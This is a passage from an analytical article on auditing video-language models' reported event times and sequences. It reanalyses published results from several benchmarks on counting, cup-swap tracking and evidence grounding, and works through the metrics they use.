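The change to 4 FPS also replaced native video with separate pictures, which evidently received far more input tokens (the units into which software divides a model's input) per frame. Baskar and colleagues' cost table implies about 1,660 input tokens per trial for native video. Separate pictures at one per second used about 20,300, roughly twelve times as many for the same number of frames. Google's default of 70 tokens per video frame fits the first figure. According to Google's developer guide, higher resolution makes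 small details easier to identify, so Gemini may have counted better partly because each picture was sharper. Comparing separate pictures at 1 FPS and 4 FPS would be fairer. Baskar and colleagues ran both but published report scores only for 4 FPS.

### Three frames around every contact

For a contact at 5.0 seconds, the keyframe condition gives the model frames from 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 seconds, so the model does not have to search the clip for contacts. Gemini's accuracy was nearly perfect for one to five contacts, then fell to 66 percent for six, 57 percent for eight and almost zero for ten or twelve.

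Keyframes can also reveal the number of contacts. The model receives three pictures for each contact and no others, so if it receives fifteen, it can divide by three to get five contacts. The prompt also identifies the pictures as coming from key event windows. A model could get the right total by counting groups of similar pictures, without checking whether the ball touched a wall in any of them. Baskar and colleagues acknowledge that keyframes may reveal the count and treat the result as an upper bound.

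There is some sign that this mattered. At 4 Hz the contacts are 0.25 seconds apart, so the last picture of one group and the first of the next are only 0.05 seconds apart, and the pictures form an almost continuous run of about twelve per second. Regular frames at 10 FPS are nearly as dense, but with them Gemini was reliable at that speed only for a single contact, while with keyframes it was nearly always right for up to five. The keyframes also included the exact moment of each contact and left out some 200 pictures in which little or nothing happened. Either of these differences could have helped, as could the hint about the count.

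However, Gemini can't simply have divided the number of pictures by three. That method would work as well for twelve contacts as for two, but Gemini almost never counted twelve correctly. It would also work for state transitions, where keyframes made Gemini's counts much worse.

Baskar and colleagues attribute the drop after five contacts to a limit on retaining or accumulating events. This is plausible, because the model had a picture of every contact and still miscounted. But the test can't distinguish losing track of events from losing track of a long row of similar pictures. An evaluator could check this by adding decoy groups from moments when the ball is in mid-air and removing the line about key events from the prompt. A model that counts groups would then overcount.

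### Reported times without a clock

With keyframes, about 492 of Gemini's 501 correct answers came with a failed report, compared with 28 of 143 for native video. These results are consistent with Gemini arriving at its counts without detecting the contacts, but also with Gemini detecting the contacts and having no usable way to time them.

Google's software adds a time to native video every second, so Gemini can copy the time nearest to a contact. Separate pictures may have no such times. The printed prompt for the 4 FPS condition gives only the frame rate, so the model would have to calculate that the 21st picture comes from 5.0 seconds. It couldn't do this for keyframes, because they are unevenly spaced and the first one can come from almost anywhere in the clip. Baskar and colleagues don't mention time labels when they describe the supplied frames, but the code that built the requests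 would show whether there were any.

The reports suggest a problem with timing. With keyframes, Gemini listed 1.07 events for every actual event and usually gave the right total, but only a tenth of its times matched. A model that went through the contacts one by one and made up a time for each would produce that pattern.

At 4 FPS, Gemini's times were worse than random. The matching windows cover about 16 percent of a clip, averaged over the grid, so a random time would match about that often or slightly less. Gemini's precision was 4.7 percent. An error that shifts most times in the same direction could explain this. For example, if Gemini treated the frames as one second apart instead of a quarter of a second, it would report a contact at 6 seconds as happening at 24 seconds, the end of the clip, and later contacts as happening after the end. Replies with no readable times would also lower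 the average, so the low precision doesn't prove that this happened. Checking the raw replies for times above 24 seconds would show whether it did.

Other work shows that models can recognise an event and still fail to say when it happened. In *Your VLM Already Knows When*, Huang, Devereux and Wang (2026) asked InternVL2-8B, an older open model, when a described event occurs in videos of about 30 seconds. Only 3.8 percent of its answers had an overlap of at least one half with the true interval. They then cut each video into short clips and asked the model whether each clip showed the event, yes or no. A program recorded where the clips came from and centred an eight-second interval on the one with the strongest "yes". With no extra training, 53.4 percent of the intervals met that threshold. Three other models improved by at least 28 percentage points.

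Some of that gain came from outside the model. Eight seconds is the average length of an event in that collection, so the program started with a good estimate of how long the interval should be. Huang and colleagues removed this advantage in a separate test by comparing the true clip with another of equal length from the same video. The model gave the true clip the higher probability of "yes" in 80.5 percent of cases, so it could evidently recognise many of the events that it failed to time.

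An evaluator could ask Gemini the same kind of question about short clips from the bouncing-ball videos. Because the program would supply the times, the audit would measure whether Gemini detects contacts without also testing whether it can read a clock.

### GPT-5.6 Sol had accurate times

The strongest evidence against a missing clock as the cause of Gemini's failure comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which always received separate pictures. At 2 FPS its reports had an F1 of 60.7 percent, with 86.4 percent of the reported times matching. If the printed prompt is complete, GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the times from the frame rate, and Gemini could in principle have done the same at 4 FPS but failed to.

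With keyframes, GPT-5.6 Sol's F1 was even higher, at 71.1 percent. Three pictures of a flash don't show whether it came 4 or 14 seconds into the clip, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have received the times in some form, perhaps on the pictures or in the text around them. The printed prompt describes the windows as "extracted at t_i ± 0.1s". The real requests may have had actual times in place of t_i, just as they had an actual question in place of the word "question".

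If so, GPT-5.6 Sol could have copied the event times from the prompt, and its high F1 would be poor evidence that it detected anything. If Gemini received the same times, a lack of timing information can't explain its F1 of 9.7 percent with keyframes.

The two F1 scores also come from different tasks. Gemini's is for wall contacts, while GPT-5.6 Sol's is an average over tasks that almost certainly leaves wall contacts out. Its accuracy with keyframes was 76.4 percent on blinks and 8.5 percent on state transitions. The average of those two is 42.5 percent, exactly the overall accuracy that Baskar and colleagues report. Its results at 2 FPS fit the same calculation. (The earlier comparison between the two models at 1 FPS survives this, because Gemini's average accuracy and F1 are almost the same with or without wall contacts.)

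In Gemini's replies, the counts improved while the reports got worse. The claim is much weaker if it is about what Gemini detected in the pictures, and the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol can't settle that until somebody checks which times each model received.

### Blinks and state transitions

Keyframes had opposite effects on different tasks, and for state transitions the effect also depended on the model.

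| Model | Task | Accuracy with regular frames | Accuracy with keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Blinks | 7.1% at 1 FPS, 14.4% at 2 FPS | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | State transitions | 55.5% at 2 FPS | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | State transitions | 36.8% with native video, 40.7% at 4 FPS | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | State transitions | 26.6% with native video | 69.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | State transitions | 26.2% with 16 frames | 32.1% |

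The result for blinks makes sense because a keyframe at the scheduled time of each flash guarantees a picture of the lit object, which regular frames can miss. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't be tested with much denser regular frames because the service accepted at most 50 pictures per request, and a 24-second clip at 4 FPS needs 96.

Baskar and colleagues attribute the collapse on state transitions to the missing frames between events, arguing that a model needs continuous context to verify that a state persists and to keep track of the sequence. But the keyframes already show the whole sequence. For a clip that goes from A to B to C, the group of keyframes around the first change shows A and then B, the group around the second shows B and then C, and the state remains B between them. The keyframes were also enough for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose accuracy rose by 43 points. It may have done this by counting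 the groups, but Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same groups to count.

Another possibility is that the two stronger models counted states instead of changes. In a full video, the opening state stays on screen before anything happens, so it looks like a starting point. With keyframes, it is a single picture at the start of the row and could easily be mistaken for the first event. A model that counted it would always answer one too many.

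GPT-5.6 Sol's reporting ratio fits this idea. Listing one extra event gives a ratio of (N + 1)/N, which averages 1.31 over the nine positive counts on the grid. If the model's ratio on blinks was about 1.05, the average for the two tasks would match the published 1.18. The idea would also help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol so often gave a wrong total after an accurate list. Other combinations of ratios could also give 1.18, so this is only a guess. Anyone with the final answers could test it by checking how many are exactly one too high.

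### Testing the clock directly

To find out why Gemini's F1 collapsed at 4 FPS, an evaluator could send it the same frames twice, once without times and once with the time written before each frame. *TimeLens* (2025) compares several ways of supplying times, including printing them on the frames and listing them all in the instructions. Writing the actual time, such as "10.2s", as text before each frame worked best. The labels will probably help, since *OmniCompass* reports that timestamps substantially improved performance across its tasks.

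If labels brought F1 back to the level of native video while accuracy stayed near 29 percent, the missing time information would explain the collapse in F1. If F1 stayed near 4 percent with a parser that accepts fractions of a second, Baskar and colleagues' interpretation would be much stronger, because Gemini would be getting totals right without linking the contacts to the frames that show them.

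A third version could make every label three seconds later. A model that finds a contact in a picture and copies that picture's label should report the contact three seconds late. If the reported times don't change, the model must be getting them from somewhere else, such as the order of the pictures.

The first experiment to run is probably a simpler one that keeps native video and changes only its frame rate. Google lets developers request a custom rate, and at 4 FPS Gemini's times could include fractions of a second. Gemini would still have its built-in clock, and each frame could still use the usual number of tokens, so the 1 FPS and 4 FPS tests would differ in little besides the number of frames.

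Rescoring the existing replies would be cheaper still, as the frame-rate tests accounted for about $3,427 of the study's $3,662 in model costs. The evaluator would divide each timestamp Gemini reported at 4 FPS by four and match the results again. If Gemini had treated the frames as one second apart, F1 should rise sharply. But the evaluator shouldn't use a program to find the shift and stretch that best fit each report. The true events are evenly spaced, so any evenly spaced list of the right length would then match perfectly, including one the model made up.

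## Checking the order of events and changes of state

The order of wall contacts doesn't affect their total, but the order of swaps can affect where a ball hidden under one of several cups ends up. Suppose the cups stand at positions A, B and C, and the ball starts at A. Swapping the cups at A and B, then those at B and C, moves the ball to C. Making the same two swaps in the opposite order moves it to B. An audit of such a video has to check what changed at each step as well as the number of changes.

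*Video-MME-Logical* (Kwan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to render 3,750 test videos for 25 types of task. For a cup video, the program records where the ball starts and ends, which two cups change places in each swap, and when. The easy cup videos have four swaps in 10 seconds and the hard ones have eight in 20 seconds. Seventeen task types ask only for an answer, such as a number or the ball's final position. The other eight require the model to write out a sequence, such as the cup swaps, the moves of a card, or the order in which letters appeared. Software puts the sequence into a standard form and marks it correct only if it matches the program's record exactly.

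### Four swaps and five possible reports

An invented easy video has four positions, A to D, and a ball that starts at A. The true swaps are A–B, C–D, B–C and A–D. The ball moves to B in the first swap and to C in the third, and the other two don't move it.

| Reported swaps | Where they leave the ball | Exact match | Right swap at the right step | Right swaps in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
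| A–B, C–D, B–C, A–D | C (correct) | Yes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| A–B, C–D, B–C, A–B | C (correct) | No | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| A–C, B–D, A–C, A–C | C (correct) | No | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| A–B, B–C, C–D, A–D | A (wrong) | No | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| C–D, B–C, A–D | D (wrong) | No | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The last two columns give partial credit in different ways. One compares the lists step by step. The other finds the longest series of swaps that appears in the same order in both lists, so it gives more credit to a model that missed the first swap and got the rest right.

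Exact match gives zero to both the second and third reports, although only the third is useless. The second report's mistake is in a swap that never involved the ball, so the report still supports the answer. This could happen often, because four positions make six possible pairs and only three of them include the ball's position. If the program picks pairs at random, half of the swaps leave the ball where it is. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a report supports the answer could score the ball's path instead of every swap.

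Kwan and colleagues report a real case of this kind, in which GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, gave the correct final position of the ball but the wrong swaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the wrong number of steps for the same video. GPT-5.4's errors cancelled out only if the wrong swaps moved the ball.

Exact match also gets much harder as sequences get longer. If a model identifies each swap correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all four swaps right in 66 percent of easy videos (0.9⁴) and all eight right in 43 percent of hard ones (0.9⁸). The score falls by a third even though the model is equally accurate on each swap in both sets.

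In return, a model can hardly ever get an exact match by luck. There are 1,296 possible lists of four swaps between four positions, and about 1.7 million lists of eight. With partial credit for each step, random guessing would get a sixth of the swaps right on average. Partial credit can also give a fairly high score to a report that leads to the wrong answer, as in the last two rows of the table. It would be better to publish both scores, since the exact score limits lucky matches and the partial score distinguishes a single slip from a made-up list.

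### Answers and sequences rank the models differently

On the eight sequence tasks, people scored 96.1 percent, GPT-5.4 17.4 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.8 percent. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Think, scored 3.6 percent. These averages weight counting, ordering and state tracking equally, but four of the eight tasks test state tracking, which was the hardest category for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Weighting each task equally would lower GPT-5.4's score to about 13 percent and Gemini's to about 9 percent.

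Kwan and colleagues point out that the models rank differently when scored on their answers instead of their sequences. On the easy videos, Gemini's answers scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4's in counting (58.4 percent against 56.4) and ordering (38.5 against 38.0), but GPT-5.4 scored far higher on the sequences in both categories.

However, the category averages for answers appear to include the sequence tasks. Counting has five task types, two of which ask for sequences. If each type has equal weight, Gemini's five scores add up to 5 × 58.4 = 292. Its two sequence scores average 35 percent, contributing 70. That leaves 222 for the three answer tasks, an average of 74 percent. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives (5 × 56.4 − 2 × 63) / 3 = 52 percent.

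| Easy videos | Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers | GPT-5.4, answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sequences | GPT-5.4, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 74% | 52% | 35% | 63% |
| Ordering | 64% | 49% | 13% | 27% |
| State tracking | 20% | 15% | 8% | 2.5% |

This assumes that the published averages cover the same replies as the separate sequence scores. The published figure of 58.4 percent supports the assumption. Each task type has 50 videos per difficulty level, and 58.4 percent is exactly 146 of 250 videos, but no whole number of videos out of 150 gives that percentage.

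The reversal looks much larger when the tasks are separated, but the counting tasks are not a fair comparison because one of the three answer tasks, counting the cubes in a three-dimensional structure, has no sequence version. If Gemini got every cube question right and GPT-5.4 got none, GPT-5.4 would lead on the other two answer tasks by 78 percent to 61 percent, and there would be no reversal. The published scores don't rule out this extreme case.

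The ordering result is firmer because both answer tasks have a sequence version, although the sequence versions require more. In one task, letters flash one after another and the model picks the word from a list, so it may need only a few of the letters.

Formatting may also explain some of the reversal, if Gemini had more trouble than GPT-5.4 with the required format. Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that exact scoring can reject a correct sequence written in a different but equivalent form. Qwen3-VL-8B scored zero on the sequence tasks at every difficulty level, which may partly reflect its formatting, as with the InternVL3.5 models' missing times.

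These scores also don't give an accidental correctness rate. The release on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, contains 3,750 questions and 3,750 videos, which suggests that no video has both an answer question and a sequence question. The GPT-5.4 cups example suggests that some sequence replies also include the final position, so Kwan and colleagues could probably calculate the rate for those tasks from their existing replies.

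State tracking has no reversal, and both models did badly. Three of its four answer tasks are multiple choice, so guessing could account for most of the correct answers. On sequences, Gemini fell from 8 percent on easy videos to 0.5 percent on hard ones. This drop is not good evidence that Gemini recognised individual swaps less well in longer videos, because 8 percent over four steps corresponds to about 53 percent accuracy per step, and the same accuracy over eight steps would give 0.6 percent. The calculation is crude, since the average also includes card tasks and 0.5 percent is a single video out of 200.

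### Training on short sequences

Kwan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on up to 500,000 rendered examples, all of them easy. When the examples included written solutions based on the program's record, overall accuracy across all 25 task types rose from 11.9 percent to a peak of 39.2 percent with 375,000 examples, then fell to 37.7 percent with all 500,000. With training on answers alone, accuracy peaked at 30.6 percent. Kwan and colleagues don't publish a separate sequence score for the trained models.

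The gains were uneven. With 375,000 training examples, accuracy on hard questions about motion and geometry rose from 12.5 to 69.5 percent, but accuracy on hard state tracking fell from 4.8 to 4.2 percent. On hard counting, the model scored 20.4 percent after training on 25,000 examples and 3.2 percent after training on 375,000. More training on short sequences seems to have made the model worse at long ones, perhaps because it learned how many events an easy video usually contains. Comparing the lengths of its reported sequences with the true lengths would test that explanation.

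The trained model can also write a convincing false report. In one published example with four cups, it listed five swaps with their times and correctly followed the ball through that list to C, but the answer key gives A. GPT-5.4 answered B after writing that the ball commonly ends up under B or C, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described three rearrangements that led to D. Only the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B answered A, and its published reply lists no swaps.

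### Reading the events and working out the state

A model that gives the wrong final position for a hidden object may have misread the swaps, or read them correctly and lost track of the object. *VideoReasonBench* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tests these abilities with separate questions. Each video shows 5 to 14 operations, such as swapping cups on a board, some with coins under them, and reveals the hidden state only at the start or the end. One question asks for part of the sequence of operations, in order. Another asks for the hidden state at the end of the video, or at the start if the reveal comes last. A language model judges each reply against the true answer.

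They also replaced some of the videos with text that summarised the key information.

| Model | Input | Order of operations | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Video | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Video | 44.6% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 86.7% | 84.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Video | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Text | 62.5% | 7.5% |

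Gemini 2.5 Flash could usually work out the hidden state when given the operations in writing, so its trouble with the videos was mainly in identifying the operations. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also had trouble working out the state. Given the operations in text, it could often repeat them in order but almost never worked out the resulting state. These are 2025 models, and their scores matter less now than the method. An evaluator could apply it to the cup videos by giving a model the true list of swaps and asking where the ball is.

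Accuracy fell less with length than independent errors would predict. On two types of video, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.8 percent with 5 to 9 operations to 51.7 percent with 25 to 29. If it had the same independent chance of error at every operation, accuracy would have fallen to about 24 percent. Some questions need only part of the sequence, and errors probably cluster in videos that are hard for the model. The 43 percent calculated above for eight swaps is therefore probably too low for a real model with 90 percent accuracy per swap.

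Another VideoReasonBench question asks for a series of moves that would produce a given arrangement. Many answers can be right, so a program carries out the model's moves and checks the result. This is sensible for scoring a plan but would be a poor way to score reported events. The third list in the table of five reports would pass, because its invented swaps also leave the ball at C.

### Swaps without arrows

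Liu and Lee (2026) point out in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that VideoReasonBench marks each cup swap with arrows. A model can read an arrow from a single frame without following any movement. Their own test, VET-Bench, has no arrows. It consists of 50 cup videos and 50 card videos, each with three identical objects and five two-second swaps. Every existing model they tested scored close to the one third expected from guessing, including Gemini 3 Pro at 34 percent.

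They found similar results in real footage. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80 percent on the cup videos in the Perception Test, an established benchmark, but some of those cups were transparent or looked different from one another. It scored 31 percent on the 65 videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap.

Liu and Lee examined written swap lists as examples but didn't score them. Gemini 3 Pro's lists were logically consistent, and one published list of cup swaps is entirely correct. Others name the wrong cups or include swaps that never happened. For a video with no swaps, Gemini 3 Flash reported seven, about one per second, and gave the wrong final cup because it correctly tracked the ball through these invented swaps. Both Gemini models often made this mistake when asked where the ball was at the end, but they were nearly always right when asked where it was at the start. The wording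 of the question about the end may have implied that there was a shuffle.

Liu and Lee also argue that models need to write down intermediate steps for this task. They prove that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, can't track five or more identical objects through arbitrarily long videos if it has a fixed number of layers and answers directly. The proof relies on a widely held conjecture about computational complexity. It doesn't cover videos with three cups and five swaps, but a small Qwen model trained on the answers to 500 such videos still did no better than chance after 60 passes through the data.

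Liu and Lee had more success with Molmo2, an open model that its developers had already trained to track objects. They used 300 text-only examples to teach it to write the object's coordinates every half second before answering, and its accuracy rose from near chance to 91 percent. The answer depends only on the last coordinate, so the rest of the path could be wrong even when the answer is right. But a path with so many points is easier to audit than a list of swaps. In one failed reply, the cup's horizontal position changes from 292 to 765 in half a second, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, though it usually moves by at most about 200. An evaluator could detect such a jump without a record of the true swaps.

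Training that improves a model's counting doesn't necessarily improve its tracking. In *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026), training on real videos raised another open model's accuracy on running totals by about four percentage points. On the VET-Bench cups, the paper's training method raised accuracy only from 31 to 33 percent, which is still chance level.

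## Checking evidence in natural video

No program logs what happens in a home video or a cooking lesson, so to check a model's report, evaluators ask people to watch the video and mark when things happen. Usually the annotators mark only the stretches that support the answer to a particular question, and the model has to name the same stretches. Researchers call these stretches evidence, and call an answer grounded if the model also points to the right evidence.

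An action such as pouring milk into a cup takes several seconds, unlike a wall contact, so annotators mark when each event starts and ends. Evaluators then need to measure how well the reported interval matches the annotated one, instead of checking whether a reported time falls within a tolerance of the annotated time.

### Overlap in place of a tolerance

The usual measure is temporal intersection over union (tIoU), the length two intervals share divided by the total length they cover together. Suppose an annotator marked 20 to 30 seconds and a model reports 24 to 36 seconds. The intervals share 6 seconds and together cover 16, so tIoU is 6/16, or 0.375. A second measure, intersection over prediction (IoP), divides the shared length by the length of the reported interval, which gives 6/12, or 0.50.

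These are the results for four possible reports of the same event.

| Reported interval | Shared | Covered together | tIoU | IoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–36 s | 6 s | 16 s | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 25–27 s | 2 s | 10 s | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 15–40 s | 10 s | 25 s | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 31–41 s | 0 s | 20 s | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second report lies inside the marked stretch and may well show everything a viewer needs, but it has a low tIoU. The third has the highest tIoU of the four, although 15 of its 25 seconds fall outside the marked stretch. The fourth begins just after the event ends, so its tIoU is zero, the same as for an interval from a different part of the video.

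Evaluators pass or fail each report by comparing its overlap to a threshold, typically 0.3 or 0.5. The first and third reports pass with a tIoU threshold of 0.3, while the first and second pass with an IoP threshold of 0.5.

### An early test of grounded answers

*Can I Trust Your Answer?* (Xiao, Yao and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) stated the problem for video and introduced a benchmark called NExT-GQA. The benchmark builds on NExT-QA, an existing set of multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. Students marked the stretches of video needed to answer 8,911 of those questions. At least two people marked each question, and a further check settled the final interval. The marked stretches last about 7 seconds in videos of about 40 seconds.

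An answer counts as grounded on NExT-GQA if it is correct and the IoP is at least 0.5. Xiao and colleagues chose IoP because any moment that reveals the answer should count, even if it is only part of the marked stretch. The model that answered best got 69 percent of the questions right, but only 16 percent both right and grounded. According to *Can I Trust Your Answer?*, people scored 93.3 and 82.1 percent. (The paper's introduction describes the 16 percent as a share of correct answers. By its own definition it is a share of all questions, so about 23 percent of the model's correct answers were grounded.)

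These models did not report times, so for most of them the researchers inferred an interval from the model's attention, which is the set of weights it gave to different moments of the video. A poor interval could therefore mean that the model used the wrong moment, or that attention is a poor guide to the moment it used.

The published figures suggest that the inferred intervals held very little information. One model answered 57.9 percent of the questions correctly, and 24.1 percent of its intervals passed the IoP threshold. If the two were independent, 14.0 percent of the questions would have had both a correct answer and a passing interval. In fact, 14.7 percent did, so correct answers had passing intervals only slightly more often than wrong answers. The marked stretches also fill about a fifth of each video, so a very short interval placed at random would pass about as often as the model's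 did.

Newer models write their own intervals, which makes the test much closer to a trace audit. In *EG-VQA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran several of these models on NExT-GQA. VideoChat-R1 answered 75.6 percent of the questions correctly, but only 20.7 percent of its answers were both correct and grounded. Its successor, VideoChat-R1.5, answered 77.9 percent correctly, but only 9.1 percent of its answers were both correct and grounded. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (2026) still uses grounded accuracy as its main measure. *Chain-of-Glimpse* (2026) reports a grounded accuracy of 32.1 percent, twice the 2023 figure.

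### Counting with every instance marked

*AV-Reasoner* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CG-AV-Counting, a benchmark of counting questions with annotations that mark every item in the count. It has 1,027 questions about 497 videos, each over ten minutes long. Annotators watched the video, drafted an answer, and then marked each thing they had counted, for a total of 5,845 clues. They gave each event a start and an end, and drew a box around each object, usually where it first appeared. For questions about attributes such as colour, they also sorted the boxes into groups.

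If the number of clues differed from the draft answer, the question went to arbitration to decide whether to keep it. This comparison partly substitutes for the replay that can check an executable trace. It can catch an annotator who counted five events and marked four, but not one who overlooked the same event both times.

Lu and colleagues score the located instances with a formula that combines overlap and count. For one group of instances it is:

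score = 100 × √(location accuracy × count factor)

A program computes location accuracy by pairing reported instances with marked ones and averaging their overlap over all marked instances, counting unpaired marked instances as zero. The count factor is 1 minus the ratio of the counting error to the true count, with a minimum of zero.

Suppose a video has four marked events and a model reports five. Three of the reported events overlap marked events by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the fourth marked event has no match. The location accuracy is 1.6/4, or 0.40. The count factor is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The score is 100 × √(0.40 × 0.75), or about 55.

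Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right count for 40.8 percent of the questions but scored 6.7 for locating what it counted. People got 85.0 percent of the counts right and scored 71.9 for locating them. Formatting errors explain little of the gap, since 95 percent of Gemini's replies had the required format.

The square root in the location score makes low values look better than they are, and the score isn't a percentage of anything. A model that reports the right number of events with an average overlap of only 0.01 scores 10. The score of 6.7 also covers questions about objects, for which the model received selected frames and had to draw boxes on them, so some of its failures are errors in drawing boxes rather than in timing. Only the questions about events test the same ability as a trace audit.

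### Matching on time and meaning

In the rendered clips, a reported wall contact could match on time even if it named the wrong wall. EG-VQA, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, checks descriptions as well as times. The model answers a question in its own words and lists its evidence as time intervals with descriptions. In a video about making a lemon battery, for instance, "Roll the lemons" describes the interval from 30 to 34 seconds. A reported event matches a marked one only if the intervals overlap enough and the descriptions are similar enough in meaning.

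To compare meanings, software converts each description into a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. It then pairs the events one-to-one and calculates F1 from the number of pairs. Huang and colleagues do this at three settings and report the average F1.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Luna | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct answers | 32.1% | 56.7% |
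| F1, overlap at least 0.3, similarity at least 0.5 | 25.6% | 84.6% |
| F1, overlap at least 0.3, similarity at least 0.75 | 4.1% | 47.7% |
| F1, overlap at least 0.5, similarity at least 0.75 | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Average of the three F1 scores | 10.6% | 56.3% |
| Joint score for answer and evidence | 6.8 | 33.8 |

The first two F1 settings differ only in how closely the wording must match the reference, yet people's F1 falls from 84.6 to 47.7 percent. People found the same events at the same times but described them differently from the reference, so the stricter threshold largely measures phrasing. It also inflates the ratio of people's F1 to the model's, from about 3 to nearly 12. The first setting is the better measure of whether GPT-5.6 Luna found the evidence, and the model still did badly there.

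To compute the joint score, Huang and colleagues multiply each answer's points (1, 0.5 or 0) by an evidence score without thresholds. In that evidence score, a matched event counts as its overlap times its similarity, so an event with 0.7 for both counts as only 0.49. A joint score of 6.8 therefore doesn't mean that 6.8 percent of the answers had good evidence.

Dividing the joint score by the average answer credit gives the average evidence score for answers that earned full or partial credit. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.15 out of 1 for evidence, with an average answer credit of 45.95 out of 100. People averaged 0.48, with an answer credit of 70.95.

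Guessing seems to matter little, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer credit fell from 28.0 to 4.4 when the researchers removed the video. Invalid questions are a bigger concern, because GPT-4o wrote the questions from lists of video segments that annotators had corrected. Two other models screened the questions, and people settled the disagreements. Annotators then checked 1,000 at random and removed 44 as invalid. If the other 10,900 or so are invalid at the same rate, nearly 500 invalid questions remain.

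### How closely people match the marks

The marked intervals are less certain than a program's log, since even careful people match them only roughly. On NExT-GQA, people's intervals had an average tIoU of 0.61 with the marked ones, and about 30 percent fell below 0.5. EG-VQA shows how the agreement changes with the threshold, using F1 scores based only on the times and not the descriptions.

| Overlap required | People | GPT-5.6 Luna |
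|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.3 | 89.5% | 41.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| 0.7 | 43.5% | 9.8% |

People mostly agree with the annotators about which parts of the video matter, but much less about where those parts begin and end. Pouring milk, for example, could begin when a hand reaches for the carton, when the carton tilts, or when the milk appears. At a threshold of 0.7, a model loses marks for choosing a different start or end from the annotator, and people lose more than half of their marks for the same reason.

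The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 are therefore more informative. GPT-5.6 Luna is far behind people even at 0.1, where exact boundaries hardly matter, so ambiguous boundaries can't explain its poor score.

Human scores are still only an indirect measure of how reliable the marks are. The EG-VQA figures come from three people and 200 questions, and the participants may have been less careful than the annotators. Only 56.7 percent of their answers were fully correct, which could reflect hard questions, narrow reference answers or lapses of attention. If two trained annotators marked the same videos independently, scoring one against the other would separate ambiguous evidence from careless participants. A model that matched the second annotator's score would agree with the marks as well as that annotator does, and a higher score would mean little.

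### Five levels of help

*VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same 500 questions with different amounts of help and then with stricter requirements. The videos average 11 minutes, and many answers depend on a small object or a brief moment. People marked time intervals for 442 of the questions and drew boxes on key frames for 372. The human scores below come from a random sample of 50 questions.

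| Level | The model receives | Success requires | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The video, with marked intervals and boxes in writing | A correct answer | 40.0% | 32.0% | – |
| 2 | The video, with marked intervals in writing | A correct answer | 33.0% | 22.2% | – |
| 3 | The video only | A correct answer | 24.8% | 18.8% | 67.6% |
| 4 | The video only | Also intervals with a tIoU above 0.3 | 14.2% | 6.4% | 63.5% |
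| 5 | The video, with key-frame times for the boxes | Also boxes with an overlap above 0.3 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 55.8% |

The 1.8 percent that Meng and colleagues emphasise reflects the difficulty of drawing boxes more than the difficulty of finding events. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 124 questions correctly at Level 3, and for 71 of them (57 percent) it also gave a good enough interval. Requiring boxes as well reduced the 71 to 9. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 32 of 94 correct answers (34 percent) had a good enough interval. Both shares could be slightly too low, because a question without marked intervals can't pass Level 4. When Gemini answered correctly, it usually pointed to roughly the right part of the video, even on questions that were meant to be very hard.

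However, the model gives its answer and the intervals in response to separate requests, so a pass at Level 4 doesn't show that it based its original answer on the right event. Meng and colleagues chose separate requests partly because some models couldn't follow a format with several fields. When they tried a single request on 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro's Level 4 score fell from 10 to 7 percent, but a difference of three questions is too small to tell us much.

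Overlap works badly for very short events. One marked event in VideoZeroBench lasts 0.04 seconds. A model reported 135 to 137 seconds, which covers the event, and got a tIoU of 0.04/2, or 0.02. To pass the threshold, an interval would have to be shorter than about 0.13 seconds. A model that writes whole seconds, or receives one frame per second, could not realistically pass. IoP is also 0.02 here, so it would not help. A tolerance around a single time, as in the audit of wall contacts, would suit such events better.

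### Evidence for causes, and a test with wrong evidence

*EgoSPARK* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) requires more detailed evidence. The benchmark uses first-person recordings of people handling objects, with questions about causes and consequences. One question is what would happen if the milk were not poured into the cup. Its key events are pouring the milk and stirring it into the coffee. A model has to give a time interval for each event, draw boxes around the hands, tools and objects involved, and state whether one event caused or enabled another.

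A program pairs reported and marked events, adds up their overlaps and divides by the number of events in the longer list. The events pass if the result is at least 0.3. Suppose there are two marked events and a model reports only one event, which overlaps one of them by 0.7. The result is 0.7/2, or 0.35, which passes. If the model also reports two events that match nothing, the result is 0.7/3, or about 0.23, which fails.

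On the 1,639 questions whose evidence people had verified, GPT-6.1 Sol had the best answers.

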